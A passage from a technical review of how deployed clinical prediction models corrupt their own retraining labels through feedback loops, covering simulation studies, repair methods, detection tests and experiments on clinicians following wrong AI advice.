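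The example suggests why. With a false positive rate of 0.2 and a mortality of 10%, each new batch of 1,000 patients contains 100 real deaths and 180 false ones. Almost two thirds of the patients labelled as deaths would have lived, and the old model had flagged all of them. A frozen model's training data leaves out 20 years of change in medicine and patients, but all its labels are correct.

The way of updating also made a difference. Adam and colleagues compared five methods using logistic regression:

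- A single training step on the newest batch alone produced the worst rise in the false positive rate.
- Refitting fully on the past year alone was also among the worst.
- A single step on all the new data, without the original training set, caused a sharp rise at first and later came close to a full refit on everything.
- A single step on all data, including the original set, and a full refit on all data had the smallest rises.

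Earlier research by Nestor and colleagues on the same hospital's data favoured refitting on the past year, because that method adapted fastest when the hospital changed its record system in 2008. It adapts quickly because it discards older records, but those include the original records, the only ones the model never influenced, so each version learns from labels that the previous version has just altered. A hospital therefore cannot choose an update method only by how well it copes with drift.

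On artificial data with ten variables, a model trained on 100 records deteriorated at first but recovered as 1,000 more arrived. Adam and colleagues attribute the recovery to the simplicity of the task, because there were soon enough correctly labelled records to outweigh the mislabelled ones. The models did not recover this way on the intensive-care records, which were more complex and imbalanced.

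### Clinicians who trust the model less

Adam and colleagues also simulated clinicians who do not always follow the model. Under constant trust, a clinician follows the model with a fixed probability, between 0.5 and 0.9, and otherwise uses their own judgement, which also has a false positive rate. Less trust slowed the rise in the model's errors considerably. The clinicians' own false positive rate mattered much less, with similar curves at rates of 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

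Under conditional trust, clinicians' trust at each update equals one minus the model's previous false positive rate, so a rate of 0.2 gives a trust of 0.8. This reduced the damage for XGBoost, which builds a prediction from many small decision trees added in sequence, but not for the random forest.

The failure came from the way the simulation measured the model's errors. Because the new labels were corrupted, Adam and colleagues calculated the false positive rate on the original training patients. The random forest's threshold had to rise quickly to keep the false positive rate at 0.2 across all the accumulated data, which reduced false alarms among the original patients. As the measured rate fell, the clinicians' trust rose, and the loop continued.

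Real clinicians would have even less information for judging the model, because they have no clean set of patients on which to check it. On a ward where the alarms cause the deaths they predict, almost every alarm appears correct, so a clinician who judged the model by its results would come to trust it more.

### A test for the loop

Adam and colleagues propose detecting the problem from hospital records by monitoring the recorded true positive rate, the share of patients labelled as deaths whom the model had flagged. In the 1,000-patient example, this rate is 80 of 100, or 0.80, before deployment. Under full trust, the 180 extra death labels all belong to flagged patients, so the rate rises to 260 of 280, or 0.93. A t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, then compares the rates before and after deployment.

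They ran the test on shuffled intensive-care data, using XGBoost and a threshold that stayed fixed after the first training. The table gives the number of new records needed to detect the loop and the model's false positive rate at that point.

| Initial false positive rate | Training records | New records before detection | False positive rate at detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 40 | 0.254 |
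| 0.05 | 1,000 | 440 | 0.051 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 0.265 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 60 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 30 | 0.456 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 20 | 0.192 |

With 1,000 training records, the test detected a problem before the model had deteriorated. With 100, the model's false positive rate had more than doubled by the time the test detected a problem. These detection times are probably optimistic, because twenty new records would contain about two real deaths and four false death labels, which is very little data for any test.

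The test also relies on clinicians fully trusting the model. If only one false alarm in ten ended in a death, the recorded true positive rate in the example would rise from 0.80 to 0.83 (98 of 118). By a standard sample-size calculation, a hospital would need about 2,500 recorded deaths in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. Even a clear rise would not prove a loop exists, because a change in patient mix could also raise the rate.

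### Threshold and model choice

Two years later, in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), the same team studied what a developer can do before deployment. They count only wrong predictions that change labels as error amplification, and leave out correct alerts that prevent an outcome. In their experiments on the intensive-care data, they trained on 1996–1998 and updated the models yearly afterwards. They also used two non-medical data sets, on income and credit risk. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with four hidden layers. Unless they state otherwise, every false positive became a positive label.

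Developers often set the threshold that gives the best F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who have the condition with the share of patients with the condition who are flagged. This threshold gave a false positive rate of 0.19 on the intensive-care data, 0.12 on the income data and 0.36 on the credit data. Adam and colleagues lowered the intensive-care rate to 0.09 by accepting a slightly lower initial F1 score. From about 2002 onwards, the models with the lower rate had a better AUROC on average than those using the threshold chosen to maximise F1. The four-layer network with the lower rate eventually had a better F1 score as well.

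They suggest that a developer would ideally set aside some validation data, simulate several rounds of corrupted updates on it and pick the threshold with the best average score over all rounds. Where data are too scarce, the developer can ask clinicians for the lowest acceptable performance and take the threshold with the fewest false positives that still meets it. No single false positive rate is safe everywhere, because the share of labels it corrupts depends on how many patients are free of the condition. A rate of 1% corrupts 0.99% of all labels if 99% of patients are free of it, but 0.01% if only 1% are. A stricter threshold makes the model miss more of the patients who have the condition, and developers cannot determine by simulation how many missed patients a more durable model is worth.

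More complex models amplified errors more, although model size made no clear difference at an initial false positive rate of 0.1. At 0.2, logistic regression started out best and deteriorated much less than the deeper networks. Without the feedback loop, the four-layer network overtook logistic regression once enough data had accumulated, so the flexibility that makes it better on clean data also lets it fit the false labels. A developer who compares models only at launch could therefore pick the one that will deteriorate fastest. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and weight decay, which penalises large parameters, reduced the damage substantially.

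### How many labels become wrong

The number of corrupted labels follows from the false positive rate, γ, and the number of patients whom the record lists as free of the outcome, N⁻. Suppose M patients in the new data are truly free of it. The model flags a share γ of them, and under full trust all of those become positive labels. The record then shows

N⁻ = (1 − γ)M, so M = N⁻/(1 − γ).

The number of corrupted labels is γM, which gives

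corrupted labels = γN⁻/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.2 and 720 recorded survivors, the formula gives 0.2 × 720/0.8 = 180, as in the 1,000-patient example. If only a share *p* of false alarms changes a label, *p*γ replaces γ. With *p* = 0.5, there are 810 recorded survivors, and the formula gives 0.1 × 810/0.9 = 90.

The developer has to supply a value of γ measured before deployment, for instance in a silent trial, because γ would appear to be zero in the new records. The formula also treats γ as constant, so it underestimates the number of corrupted labels if the false positive rate rises with each update.

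Adam and colleagues use this count to compare two ways of updating. Suppose a developer starts with 1,000 clean records and collects 2,000 more, with the same mortality and false positive rate as before. If the developer keeps everything, 360 of the 3,000 records have wrong labels at the end, or 12%. An extra update halfway through would train on 2,000 records, 180 of them with wrong labels, or 9%. Adam and colleagues present halving the number of wrong labels and cutting their share by a quarter as two separate advantages, but the share already reflects the number.

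If the developer instead uses a sliding window of the newest 1,000 records, 18% of the labels are wrong once the original data have dropped out, and every later update trains on a similar share of wrong labels.

The experiments matched this reasoning. Adam and colleagues updated models after every 500, 1,000 or 2,500 new records. When they added the new records to the existing training data, update frequency did not significantly affect average performance. When they trained on a sliding window of 5,000 records, frequent updates did more harm than infrequent ones, but only after the window had moved past the original training data. They shuffled the data for these runs, which removed any drift, so the comparison omits the main benefit of a sliding window, which is adapting to change. A hospital whose patients are changing quickly would have to weigh that benefit against the label corruption.

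Generative models show a similar pattern. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, an article on simulated patients, cites experiments in which models collapsed when developers replaced real training data with generated data, but could stay stable when they kept the real data and added generated data to it.

### Which repairs worked

Both papers test ways of cleaning the new records before an update. Most of these methods remove suspicious records, but two adjust the training instead. Every row of the table except the last covers the intensive-care data.

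| Repair | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every flagged patient | Update only on patients the model did not flag | Best in both papers |
| Drop random deaths | Remove as many recorded deaths as the rise in mortality implies | Nearly as good (2020) |
| Drop uncertain flags | Remove the flagged patients with the lowest scores | Worse than random dropping (2020), some benefit (2022) |
| Reweighting | Give less weight to records that pull the model away from a clean validation set | Second best (2022), harmful when there is no loop |
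| Rescaling | Adjust predictions during training for a known rate of false labels | Third best (2022), cheap |
| Data valuation | Remove records whose absence would improve the model | Poor at finding the false labels, on non-medical data |

The most effective repair, dropping every flagged patient, was also the crudest. In the 1,000-patient example, it removes all 180 false deaths but also the 80 real deaths that the model predicted correctly. The remaining 740 patients include only 20 deaths, all of which the model missed, so the next version gets no new data on the kind of patient its predecessor rated most at risk. Adam and colleagues also found that dropping flagged patients raised the AUROC on these data even without a loop, so part of the repair's success may have another cause.

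Dropping recorded deaths at random restores the overall death rate but leaves many labels wrong. In the example, recorded mortality has risen from 10% to 28%, so the developer removes 180 of the 280 recorded deaths at random. About 64 of the remaining 100 are false.

Surprisingly, removing the least certain flags did worse than random dropping in 2020. Adam and colleagues suspect that the method's assumptions, good calibration and an unchanging patient population, did not hold. Another possible reason is that their formulas multiply the rise in mortality by the whole batch for random dropping (18% of 1,000, or 180 records), but only by the number of flagged patients for uncertain flags (18% of 260, or 47). If their code matches the formulas, removing uncertain flags left most of the false deaths in place.

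Adam and colleagues borrowed their rescaling method from one designed for surveys in which some people give false answers about sensitive matters such as drug use. If a share α of true negatives is recorded as positive, a patient with a real risk *f* has a recorded risk of α + (1 − α)*f*. Training applies this formula to the model's score and compares the result with the label. With α = 0.2, a score of 0.51 counts as 0.61, so a false "died" label pushes the score up less.

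The correction assumes that every survivor is equally likely to have a false label. In the loop, every flagged survivor has one and no other survivor does, so rescaling slows the amplification without removing the pattern that causes it. Adam and colleagues still recommend the correction because it takes little effort and improved stability on both data sets they tested it on, though less on the income data.

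Reweighting did better on the intensive-care records, but it made the model slower to learn from new data, which is a disadvantage if there is no feedback loop. It also needs a validation set with clean labels, and a hospital may not have a recent one after deployment.

Correct labels would make most of these repairs unnecessary. *CogCBR*, a system that screens people for neurodegenerative disease from the way they walk, is a small example. In a simulated deployment, the system took in about 11 wrong labels when it learned from its own confident predictions, and none when it waited for follow-up to confirm them. With confirmed labels, it reached an AUROC of 0.801 to 0.838, compared with 0.750 for a version that was never updated.

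A model that influences treatment is harder to correct this way, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient who received palliative care if they had been treated differently. Adam and colleagues suggest, but did not test, recording the clinician's opinion immediately before and after the prediction appears, for a random fraction of patients, and excluding records where the prediction seems unreliable.

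### Why systematic errors are hard to find

Data valuation is an established way of finding bad records. The simplest method is to train the model with and without a given record and compare the two models' performance on validation data. A more thorough method, Data Shapley, averages this comparison over many subsets of the training data.

Adam and colleagues tested both, along with the uncertain-flag method, on false positive labels that they had scattered at random and on ones that the loop had produced. On the income data, all three methods found random errors more often than guessing would, but they were worse at finding the loop's errors. On the credit data, none of them found the loop's errors more often than guessing would. Each run used only 200 new records, and the intensive-care data were too large to include.

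A random label error usually conflicts with the labels of similar patients. If one survivor in a group of similar survivors is labeled "died", removing that record improves the model. The loop changes the labels of all the flagged survivors at once, so each false label agrees with those of similar patients and with the model's prediction. Removing one of 180 consistent errors makes almost no difference.

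Random errors do little harm to the choice between models in the first place. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, sets out a classic result for labels that flip at random. If a model's true error rate is R, and each label flips with probability η (below one half), its expected error rate on the noisy labels is

η + R(1 − 2η).

Suppose one model is wrong for 10% of patients and another for 20%. If a fifth of the labels flip at random, their measured error rates become 26% and 32%. The gap is smaller, but the better model still has the lower measured error rate, and with enough data a developer will choose it.

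The loop can make a worse model appear more accurate than a better one. In the 1,000-patient example under full trust, a model that copies the old flags differs from the new record only on the 20 missed deaths, a measured error rate of 2%. A perfect model, which identifies exactly the 100 patients who would have died anyway, differs from the record on all 180 false deaths, a measured error rate of 18%. A developer who compared measured error rates would choose the copy, although its true error rate is 20%. More data would not help, because every new batch contains the same pattern.

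*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) similarly describes random human labeling mistakes as probably easy to fix, while errors that depend on the features of the case seem harder to fix.

### How realistic the worst case is

The 2020 paper describes its analysis as worst-case, and most of the 2022 experiments assume that every false positive changes a label. The result in the example depends on this assumption. If only a share *p* of false alarms ends in death, then by the recorded labels the perfect model is wrong for 180*p* patients and the copy for 20 + 180(1 − *p*). The copy has the lower measured error only if *p* is above 0.56. Below that, the perfect model has the lower measured error, although the false labels still distort its risk estimates.

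Adam and colleagues also tested partial adoption. They compared a model with a false positive rate of 0.2, half of whose errors became labels, with a model with a rate of 0.1, all of whose errors became labels. Both produced about the same number of false labels at the first update, but the model with the rate of 0.2 deteriorated much less. Its false labels were a random half of its errors, so patients of every type still included some correctly labelled survivors. The other model had a stricter threshold, but every patient above it was recorded as a death, so the data contained no counterexamples. Correcting labels afterwards can therefore help more than tightening the threshold, and a developer can do both.

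This result may still be too favourable, because the simulated clinicians reject alerts at random. Real clinicians are more likely to reject alerts that look wrong. They would correct the obvious errors and leave the subtle ones, which would then form a consistent pattern, as they do under full trust. The simulations also use an assumed rate at which clinicians accept wrong advice, and measuring the real rate requires experiments on people.

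When people only partly adopt a model's suggestions, the labels can even improve. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (2024) studied people choosing items to pack into a limited space with a model's help. The task has a known best answer, and at many levels of model quality people improved on the model's suggestions. A model retrained on such decisions would learn from better answers than its predecessor gave. In the study's theoretical model, retraining can settle at a good solution or a poor one. However, a packing choice is much easier to check than a prognosis, and participants could look for a better combination themselves.

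Full adoption is most plausible in end-of-life care. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* examines brain-wave tests that predict whether a patient will recover. A wrong prediction of a poor outcome can be self-fulfilling, so each use of the test adds a recording with a matching outcome to a data set that looks ideal for refining the test by machine learning. The refined test would learn the judgements already built into the old one.

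The other large assumption is that only one kind of error can change a label. This fits palliative decisions if, as Adam and colleagues assume, treatment cannot save the patients whose deaths the model missed. It also fits the ECMO example of Balcarcel and colleagues, since refusing treatment can cause a death, but offering it to a patient who would die anyway does not change the outcome. The assumption does not hold for every prognosis, because some patients with a falsely reassuring score could have lived with closer attention, and their deaths would also result from the model's error.

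When the label is a clinician's reading of a scan, the model's missed tumours can enter the record along with its false alarms. Adam and colleagues note that their results would hold in reverse if only missed cases changed labels, but they do not simulate both errors at once. If both changed labels, the record would agree completely with the old model. The repair that worked best, dropping every flagged patient, would then fail because it leaves the missed tumours in the data as healthy cases.

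Karthik, Bédard and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on a real imaging model in *Monitoring morphometric drift in lifelong learning segmentation of the spinal cord*. Their model outlines the spinal cord on MRI scans, and they had trained it on 1,631 people from 75 sites, using outlines that specialists had checked and corrected where necessary. They then replaced all of those outlines with the model's own uncorrected ones and trained a new model on them. On 49 healthy people, each scanned with six types of MRI, the new model underestimated the cord's cross-sectional area in every type, and its measurements varied more between types.

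The model did not collapse, but this was a single round of retraining. The bias matters because doctors can use this area to monitor tissue loss in multiple sclerosis. A patient measured with the old version one year and the new one the next could appear to have lost tissue.

Karthik and colleagues also propose a way to measure the bias. A developer scores the new model against outlines the old model generated and against outlines drawn by hand. A larger gap means the new model has absorbed more of the old model's errors. The method requires hand-drawn outlines, which take specialists a long time to produce.

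## Simulations in which successful treatment changes the labels

Adam and colleagues simulated the effect of wrong alerts on the record. Correct alerts can change it too, because a patient saved by an alert is recorded as a survivor. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this on intensive-care records in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) and found large losses in performance even when only one correct alert in 20 prevented a death.

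### How an averted death enters the data

The records cover about 130,000 patients. Some came from the Boston database that Adam and colleagues used, and the rest from five facilities of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury from demographics, vital signs and laboratory results.

Vaid and colleagues use the term "label inversion" for a change in the recorded outcome caused by a deployed model. Their simulation changes the labels of a fixed share of the model's correct alerts from "died" to "survived", without modeling any particular treatment.

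That share is the effective intervention rate, which Vaid and colleagues set at values from 0 to 0.75. They distinguish it from the intervention rate, the share of correct alerts that lead clinicians to change a patient's care, whether or not the change helps.

The main experiments also include neglect. When a model rates a patient as low risk, staff may pay less attention, and a patient who would otherwise have lived may die. The simulation applies this effect to 1% of the patients whom the model correctly left unflagged.

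After every update, the simulated developer resets the threshold so that the model flags 90% of the patients who die, a sensitivity of 0.90. With sensitivity fixed, the results depend on specificity, the share of survivors the model does not flag.

### Retraining the same model

For the retraining experiment, Vaid and colleagues divided the Boston records into ten equal periods. They trained a mortality model on one period, deployed it in the next, changed the labels, retrained and tested it, and then moved on to the following period. At an effective intervention rate of 0.05, one round of retraining cut the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and specificity from 0.44 to 0.27. In a group of 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, the retrained model would raise 657 false alarms instead of 504 while identifying the same number of patients who would die, 90.

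*Annals of Internal Medicine* published the study in October 2023. HealthDay (2023) reports that specificity in the journal version fell by 9% to 39% after retraining. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a 38.6% loss, which matches the top of that range. HealthDay and the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* both report 130,000 admissions, whereas the preprint describes them as patients. One person can have several admissions, so the number of people may be smaller.

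The preprint's averages over all rounds are a better guide than the single round. Average specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 at a rate of 0.05 and 0.41 at a rate of 0.5, so the 0.44 in the first comparison came from a period when even a model trained on unaltered labels did worse than usual. Specificity and sensitivity also fluctuated widely when a threshold chosen on one period's data was applied to the next period's patients.

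Performance fell for one or two rounds and then roughly levelled off. This would follow if each version trains on all the records so far and every period after the first has the same share of altered labels. The clean first period makes up half the training data after one round, a third after two and a quarter after three, so each round changes the mixture less than the one before. Shuffling the patients' admission dates made little difference, which suggests changes in medicine or in the patient population were not the main cause of the fall.

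### A later model for a linked outcome

A deployed model can also change the labels used to train a different model later. Vaid and colleagues simulated a hospital that first uses a kidney-injury model and later builds a mortality model from the same records. Kidney injury can lead to death, so preventing the injury can also prevent the death. They counted a death as linked to a kidney injury if it came within 72 hours of the injury.

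The Mount Sinai training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked. Using the kidney model changed 18 mortality labels at an effective intervention rate of 0.05 and 185 at a rate of 0.5. These counts follow from the set-up. If the model catches 90% of the 404 linked cases and treatment prevents 5% of those deaths, about 18 labels change.

| Effective intervention rate | Altered mortality labels | Specificity of the new model | AUPRC of the new model |
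|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 0.05 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 185 | 0.54 | 0.16 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, rises with the share of flagged patients who have the outcome. AUROC changed much less, from 0.86 to 0.83 at a rate of 0.5.

The loss was smaller than in the retraining experiment, but Vaid and colleagues expect such effects to add up. Death can follow sepsis or pneumonia as well as kidney injury, and a hospital may have a model for each. A model that predicts death can also change the labels for kidney injury, because closer monitoring of a patient at high predicted risk may prevent the injury. More labels change when the first model is more accurate or is used for longer.

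Treatment cannot change the label when a model diagnoses a condition the patient already has, but such a model can still affect later prognostic ones. For example, if software moves the sickest patients to the front of the queue, severe illness on arrival predicts a bad outcome less strongly. Vaid and colleagues conclude that developers should be cautious about training on data from any patient whose care a prediction influenced, even if the data come from a later admission. Nobody knows how long such data remain unsuitable.

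### Why so few altered labels did so much damage

At an effective intervention rate of 0.05, treatment saves four or five patients when a model flags 90 of 100 who would otherwise die. That changes fewer than one label in 200. With plenty of data, random changes on this scale should hardly matter. The recorded risk of flagged patients falls by a twentieth, for instance from 0.40 to 0.38, and the risk ranking changes only near the old threshold.

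The 1% neglect rule changes nearly as many labels. With a specificity of 0.44, the model leaves 396 of the 900 survivors unflagged, and neglect kills about four of them. So at the lowest rate, neglect kills almost as many simulated patients as treatment saves, and total mortality hardly changes. The rule raises the death rate among unflagged patients from 2.5% to 3.4%.

Deaths from neglect also harm the model's performance more than averted deaths do. The saved patients had high scores, so they add to the hundreds of survivors the model already flagged. The neglected patients had low scores, in a range where few patients die. To keep flagging 90% of recorded deaths, the developer must lower the threshold enough to include some of the neglected patients, which also flags many more survivors.

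A rough calculation of the effect assumes that the developer sets the threshold on the altered records and that deaths are spread evenly among the unflagged patients. Averted deaths alone would then lower specificity from 0.44 to 0.42, neglect alone to 0.33, and both together to 0.31. The simulation's figure was 0.27. The calculation exaggerates the effect of neglect, because the deaths a model misses tend to lie just below the threshold, so a smaller change in it would catch them.

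The averages fit this explanation. The neglect rate is the same at every effective intervention rate above zero, so neglect has its full effect as soon as the model has any influence. (The preprint describes a rate of zero as laboratory conditions, which implies no neglect.) Specificity fell by 12 points between rates of 0 and 0.05 but by only 7 more between 0.05 and 0.5, although ten times as many correct alerts prevented a death at 0.5 as at 0.05.

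However, neglect cannot explain the whole drop in performance. Four deaths among the lowest scores would reduce an unchanged model's AUROC from 0.82 to about 0.79, but the simulated AUROC fell to 0.74. After one round, the model had been trained on at most a fifth of the data, and a flexible model trained on few deaths can change a lot in response to a handful of labels. In the linked-outcome experiment, specificity also fell most at the first step, even though the neglect rule there applied to only 1% of the kidney injuries the model missed, or about one in 1,000 of all kidney injuries.

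Vaid and colleagues argue that retraining impairs a model "with no or minimal consideration of neglect". But all their main results include neglect, and they do not report in the preprint's main text how much of the fall remains without it. The losses at low rates are therefore weak evidence that averted deaths alone can ruin a model. The further losses at higher rates are better evidence, because neglect stays at 1% while the number of averted deaths grows.

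### Why the repairs helped only in part

Vaid and colleagues tested two repairs. One adds a variable that marks patients whose clinicians acted on a prediction, and the other removes those patients before training. When the developer retrained the same model, the repairs restored most of the AUPRC but not the specificity. For the later mortality model, they helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones.

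The neglect rule may explain the first result. Both repairs deal with patients whom the model flagged, and the AUPRC depends heavily on the patients with the highest scores. Neglected patients never triggered an alert, so they stay in the data, unmarked, as unexpected deaths. Specificity at 90% sensitivity depends on these low-scoring deaths.

Vaid and colleagues report that models overfit to the marker and then perform worse on new patients. If the marker identifies only patients whom an alert saved, every marked patient in the training data survived, so the model learns to predict survival from the marker. A new patient has no marker when the model makes its prediction, because nobody has acted on that prediction yet.

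In real records, the marker could mislead in the opposite direction because, as Sperrin and colleagues warned, an ordinary regression can make treatment look harmful. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) point out in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that the model then gives even higher scores to patients whom treatment saves, which widens the gap between prediction and outcome.

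Removing patients requires the hospital to know whose care a prediction changed, and the simulation assumes that it does. Without such records, the developer would have to drop everyone the model flagged, which is 594 of 1,000 patients at a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.44. The remaining 406 include only ten of the original 100 deaths. Dropping flagged patients was the best repair in Adam and colleagues' simulations, but their models flagged a much smaller share of patients. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals start recording which predictions clinicians act on, and say this would mean suspending the models until the software can record this.

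XGBoost, the tree-based method, deteriorated less than LASSO, a regression that drops weak predictors. In Adam and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, simpler models tended to deteriorate less. One possible reason is that the false labels in those experiments followed a consistent pattern that a flexible model could copy, whereas averted deaths fall at random among the flagged patients.

### Errors in opposite directions

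Balcarcel and colleagues call a loop positive if it reinforces a prediction and negative if it counteracts one. Adam and colleagues simulated positive loops, and Vaid and colleagues simulated mainly negative ones. The table compares the two kinds of loop, using the 1,000-patient example in which the model flags 80 patients who would die and 180 who would live.

| | A false alarm ends in death | A correct alert prevents death |
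|---|---|---|
| Change in the label | "Survived" becomes "died" | "Died" becomes "survived" |
| Labels that can change | Up to 180 | Up to 80 |
| Recorded mortality | Rises | Falls |
| Risk estimates after retraining | Too high | Too low for untreated patients |
| Effect if the threshold stays the same | More alerts | Fewer alerts |

The retrained mortality model in Vaid and colleagues' first experiment tended to underestimate risk. The later mortality model overestimated risk, which is surprising because the kidney model had removed deaths from the mortality model's training data. The preprint does not explain the overestimate.

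Specificity fell in both sets of simulations, although the labels were wrong in opposite directions. Adam and colleagues reset the threshold to hold the false positive rate steady on labels that contained too many deaths, so the true false positive rate rose. Vaid and colleagues held sensitivity at 90%, so any loss in the model's ability to rank patients produced more false alarms. If their simulated developer had kept a fixed threshold, the lower risk estimates would have led to fewer alerts and more missed patients. Treatment might then have alternated, as it did in the example of patients with a 0.40 risk.

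Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid adherence to wrong predictions. Their model produces a loss with much less adherence. A false alarm changes a label only if it leads a clinician to withdraw care, whereas a correct alert changes one when it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Even a successful model is therefore exposed to the second kind of loop.

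### An unchanged model that appears to fail

Averted deaths can also make a model look worse without any retraining. Ansari and colleagues took a published model that predicts adverse outcomes from hospital records and changed only the records. When the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, the simulation added one with a set probability. If that patient had the adverse outcome, the simulation then removed it with a second probability, representing how well the intervention works. As both probabilities approached one, the measured AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.36 to 0.00.

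An AUROC of 0.24 is much worse than guessing, although the model did not change. If every correct alert in the 1,000-patient example prevented a death, all 260 flagged patients would survive, and the only deaths would be the 20 that the model missed. Flagged patients would then appear safer than unflagged ones, and the AUROC would be 0.37. This is an extreme case of van Amsterdam and colleagues' finding that a falling AUROC can be a sign of benefit.

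At an effective intervention rate of 0.05, the same calculation gives a drop from 0.80 to only 0.79, so scoring a model against averted deaths cannot account for the loss of 0.08 that Vaid and colleagues found at that rate.

Ansari and colleagues also simulated a million patients cared for by 100 clinicians who varied in how readily they used the alerts. When the share of patients receiving the intervention rose by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the share of alerts that appeared correct was off by about 65%.

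### Several models at once

Hospitals that run several models have a further problem, because acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's condition and can make the other predictions out of date. For example, a kidney model and a mortality model might both score a patient at noon. If a doctor then gives fluids because of the kidney score, the mortality score no longer reflects the patient's condition.

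Vaid and colleagues simulated this with two such models at Mount Sinai. In the simulation, clinicians act on predictions in random order, and once they act on one model's prediction, the other model's prediction counts as invalid. The table shows the results for 23,053 predictions. Effective accuracy is the share of predictions that are both valid and correct.

| Intervention rate | Invalid kidney predictions | Invalid mortality predictions | Effective accuracy, kidney | Effective accuracy, mortality |
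|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 118 | 141 | 0.44 | about 0.49 |
| 0.75 | 5,841 | 6,962 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The preprint describes the growth in invalid predictions as exponential, but the counts grow more like the square of the intervention rate. When the rate rises 7.5-fold, from 0.1 to 0.75, the counts rise about 50-fold. This makes sense if a prediction becomes invalid when clinicians would have acted on both it and another prediction, and acted on the other first. That would give 115 invalid predictions at the lower rate (half of 0.1 × 0.1 × 23,053) and about 6,480 at the higher rate (half of 0.75 × 0.75 × 23,053). Conflicts therefore go from rare to common as clinicians follow more of the predictions. Adding more models or acting on false alarms made the system much less predictable.

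These figures are probably an upper limit for two models, because the simulation assumes that acting on one model's prediction always invalidates the other's. Some treatments would leave the other prediction correct. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to quantify how much a patient's condition changes and how that affects a model's output.

They recommend issuing all relevant predictions again after every change in treatment. This is resource-intensive because the models need fresh measurements each time. They also warn against producing predictions in batches every few hours, since a clinician may act on one that is already out of date. Outpatient predictions can stay out of date for longer, because a clinic may update them only at infrequent visits. Another option is to predict over a shorter period, such as 12 hours instead of three days, which leaves less time for another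 model to interfere. But fewer patients have the outcome within 12 hours, so the model has fewer cases to learn from.

Another model or test can also distort a hospital's estimate of a model's accuracy. In one of Ansari and colleagues' simulations, a second influence, such as a new biomarker, encouraged clinicians to use the same treatment that the model encouraged. The share of alerts that appeared correct was too low even when the model did not increase treatment, because treatment prompted by the biomarker prevented outcomes that the model had predicted.

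## Experiments on how far clinicians follow a wrong model

Both sets of simulations relied on assumptions about how often clinicians would act on a model's advice. Experiments can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. Researchers give doctors cases with known answers, make some of the model's advice wrong, and count how often the doctors follow the wrong advice.

### What the experiments count

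Researchers count errors differently, so two studies can report very different rates for the same behaviour. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents reading breast images, counted any answer that matched the model's wrong suggestion as automation bias. This total matters for retraining because each match puts the model's error into the record, but it includes some residents who would have made the same mistake alone. A narrower count includes only clinicians who had the right answer and dropped it after seeing the model's. A clinician who ignores the model records the same label as they would have without it, which weakens the feedback loop.

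Adam and colleagues' constant trust, the probability *p* that a clinician follows the model instead of their own judgement, connects these counts. Take a set of cases that the model gets wrong. If clinicians working alone get a share *e* of them wrong, the share they get wrong after seeing the model is

*w* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*e*, so *p* = (*w* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Here *p* is the share of correct answers that the model turns into errors. Some experiments have no unaided readings and compare right advice with wrong advice instead. Accuracy is then *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) with right advice and (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) with wrong advice, so the difference is *p*. This difference overstates *p* if clinicians follow right advice more readily than wrong advice.

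### Radiologists shown planted errors

The best-known experiment is a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for very experienced readers were 82.3% and 45.5%. By the shortcut above, *p* was about 0.60 for inexperienced readers and 0.37 for very experienced ones.

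*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) also measured what radiologists did without AI. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. The researchers excluded one radiologist who had guessed the purpose of the study. The supposed AI was wrong on 12 images, calling four cancers normal and eight healthy chests abnormal. The radiologists' miss rate on the four cancers was 2.7% when they worked alone and 33.0% with the wrong advice. On the eight healthy chests, the rate of unnecessary follow-up scans rose from 51.4% to 86.0%. The healthy chests must have been hard to read, since radiologists working alone got about half of them wrong.

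These radiologists followed the model less often when it called a case normal, contrary to the reports that Challen and colleagues cited. Here *p* was 0.31 for missed cancers and 0.71 for false alarms, perhaps because a follow-up scan is the cautious choice when in doubt. The missed cancers may still do more harm to a training set, because the CT scan soon reveals a false alarm.

Bernstein and colleagues also varied how they presented the AI's results. When they drew a box around suspicious regions, radiologists missed the four cancers 20.7% of the time instead of 33.0%. When they told radiologists that nobody would save the AI's results, the rate of unnecessary scans fell from 86.0% to 80.5%. This complicates retraining, because Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record which predictions clinicians act on, and radiologists contradicted the AI less often when they believed its output would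 stay on file.

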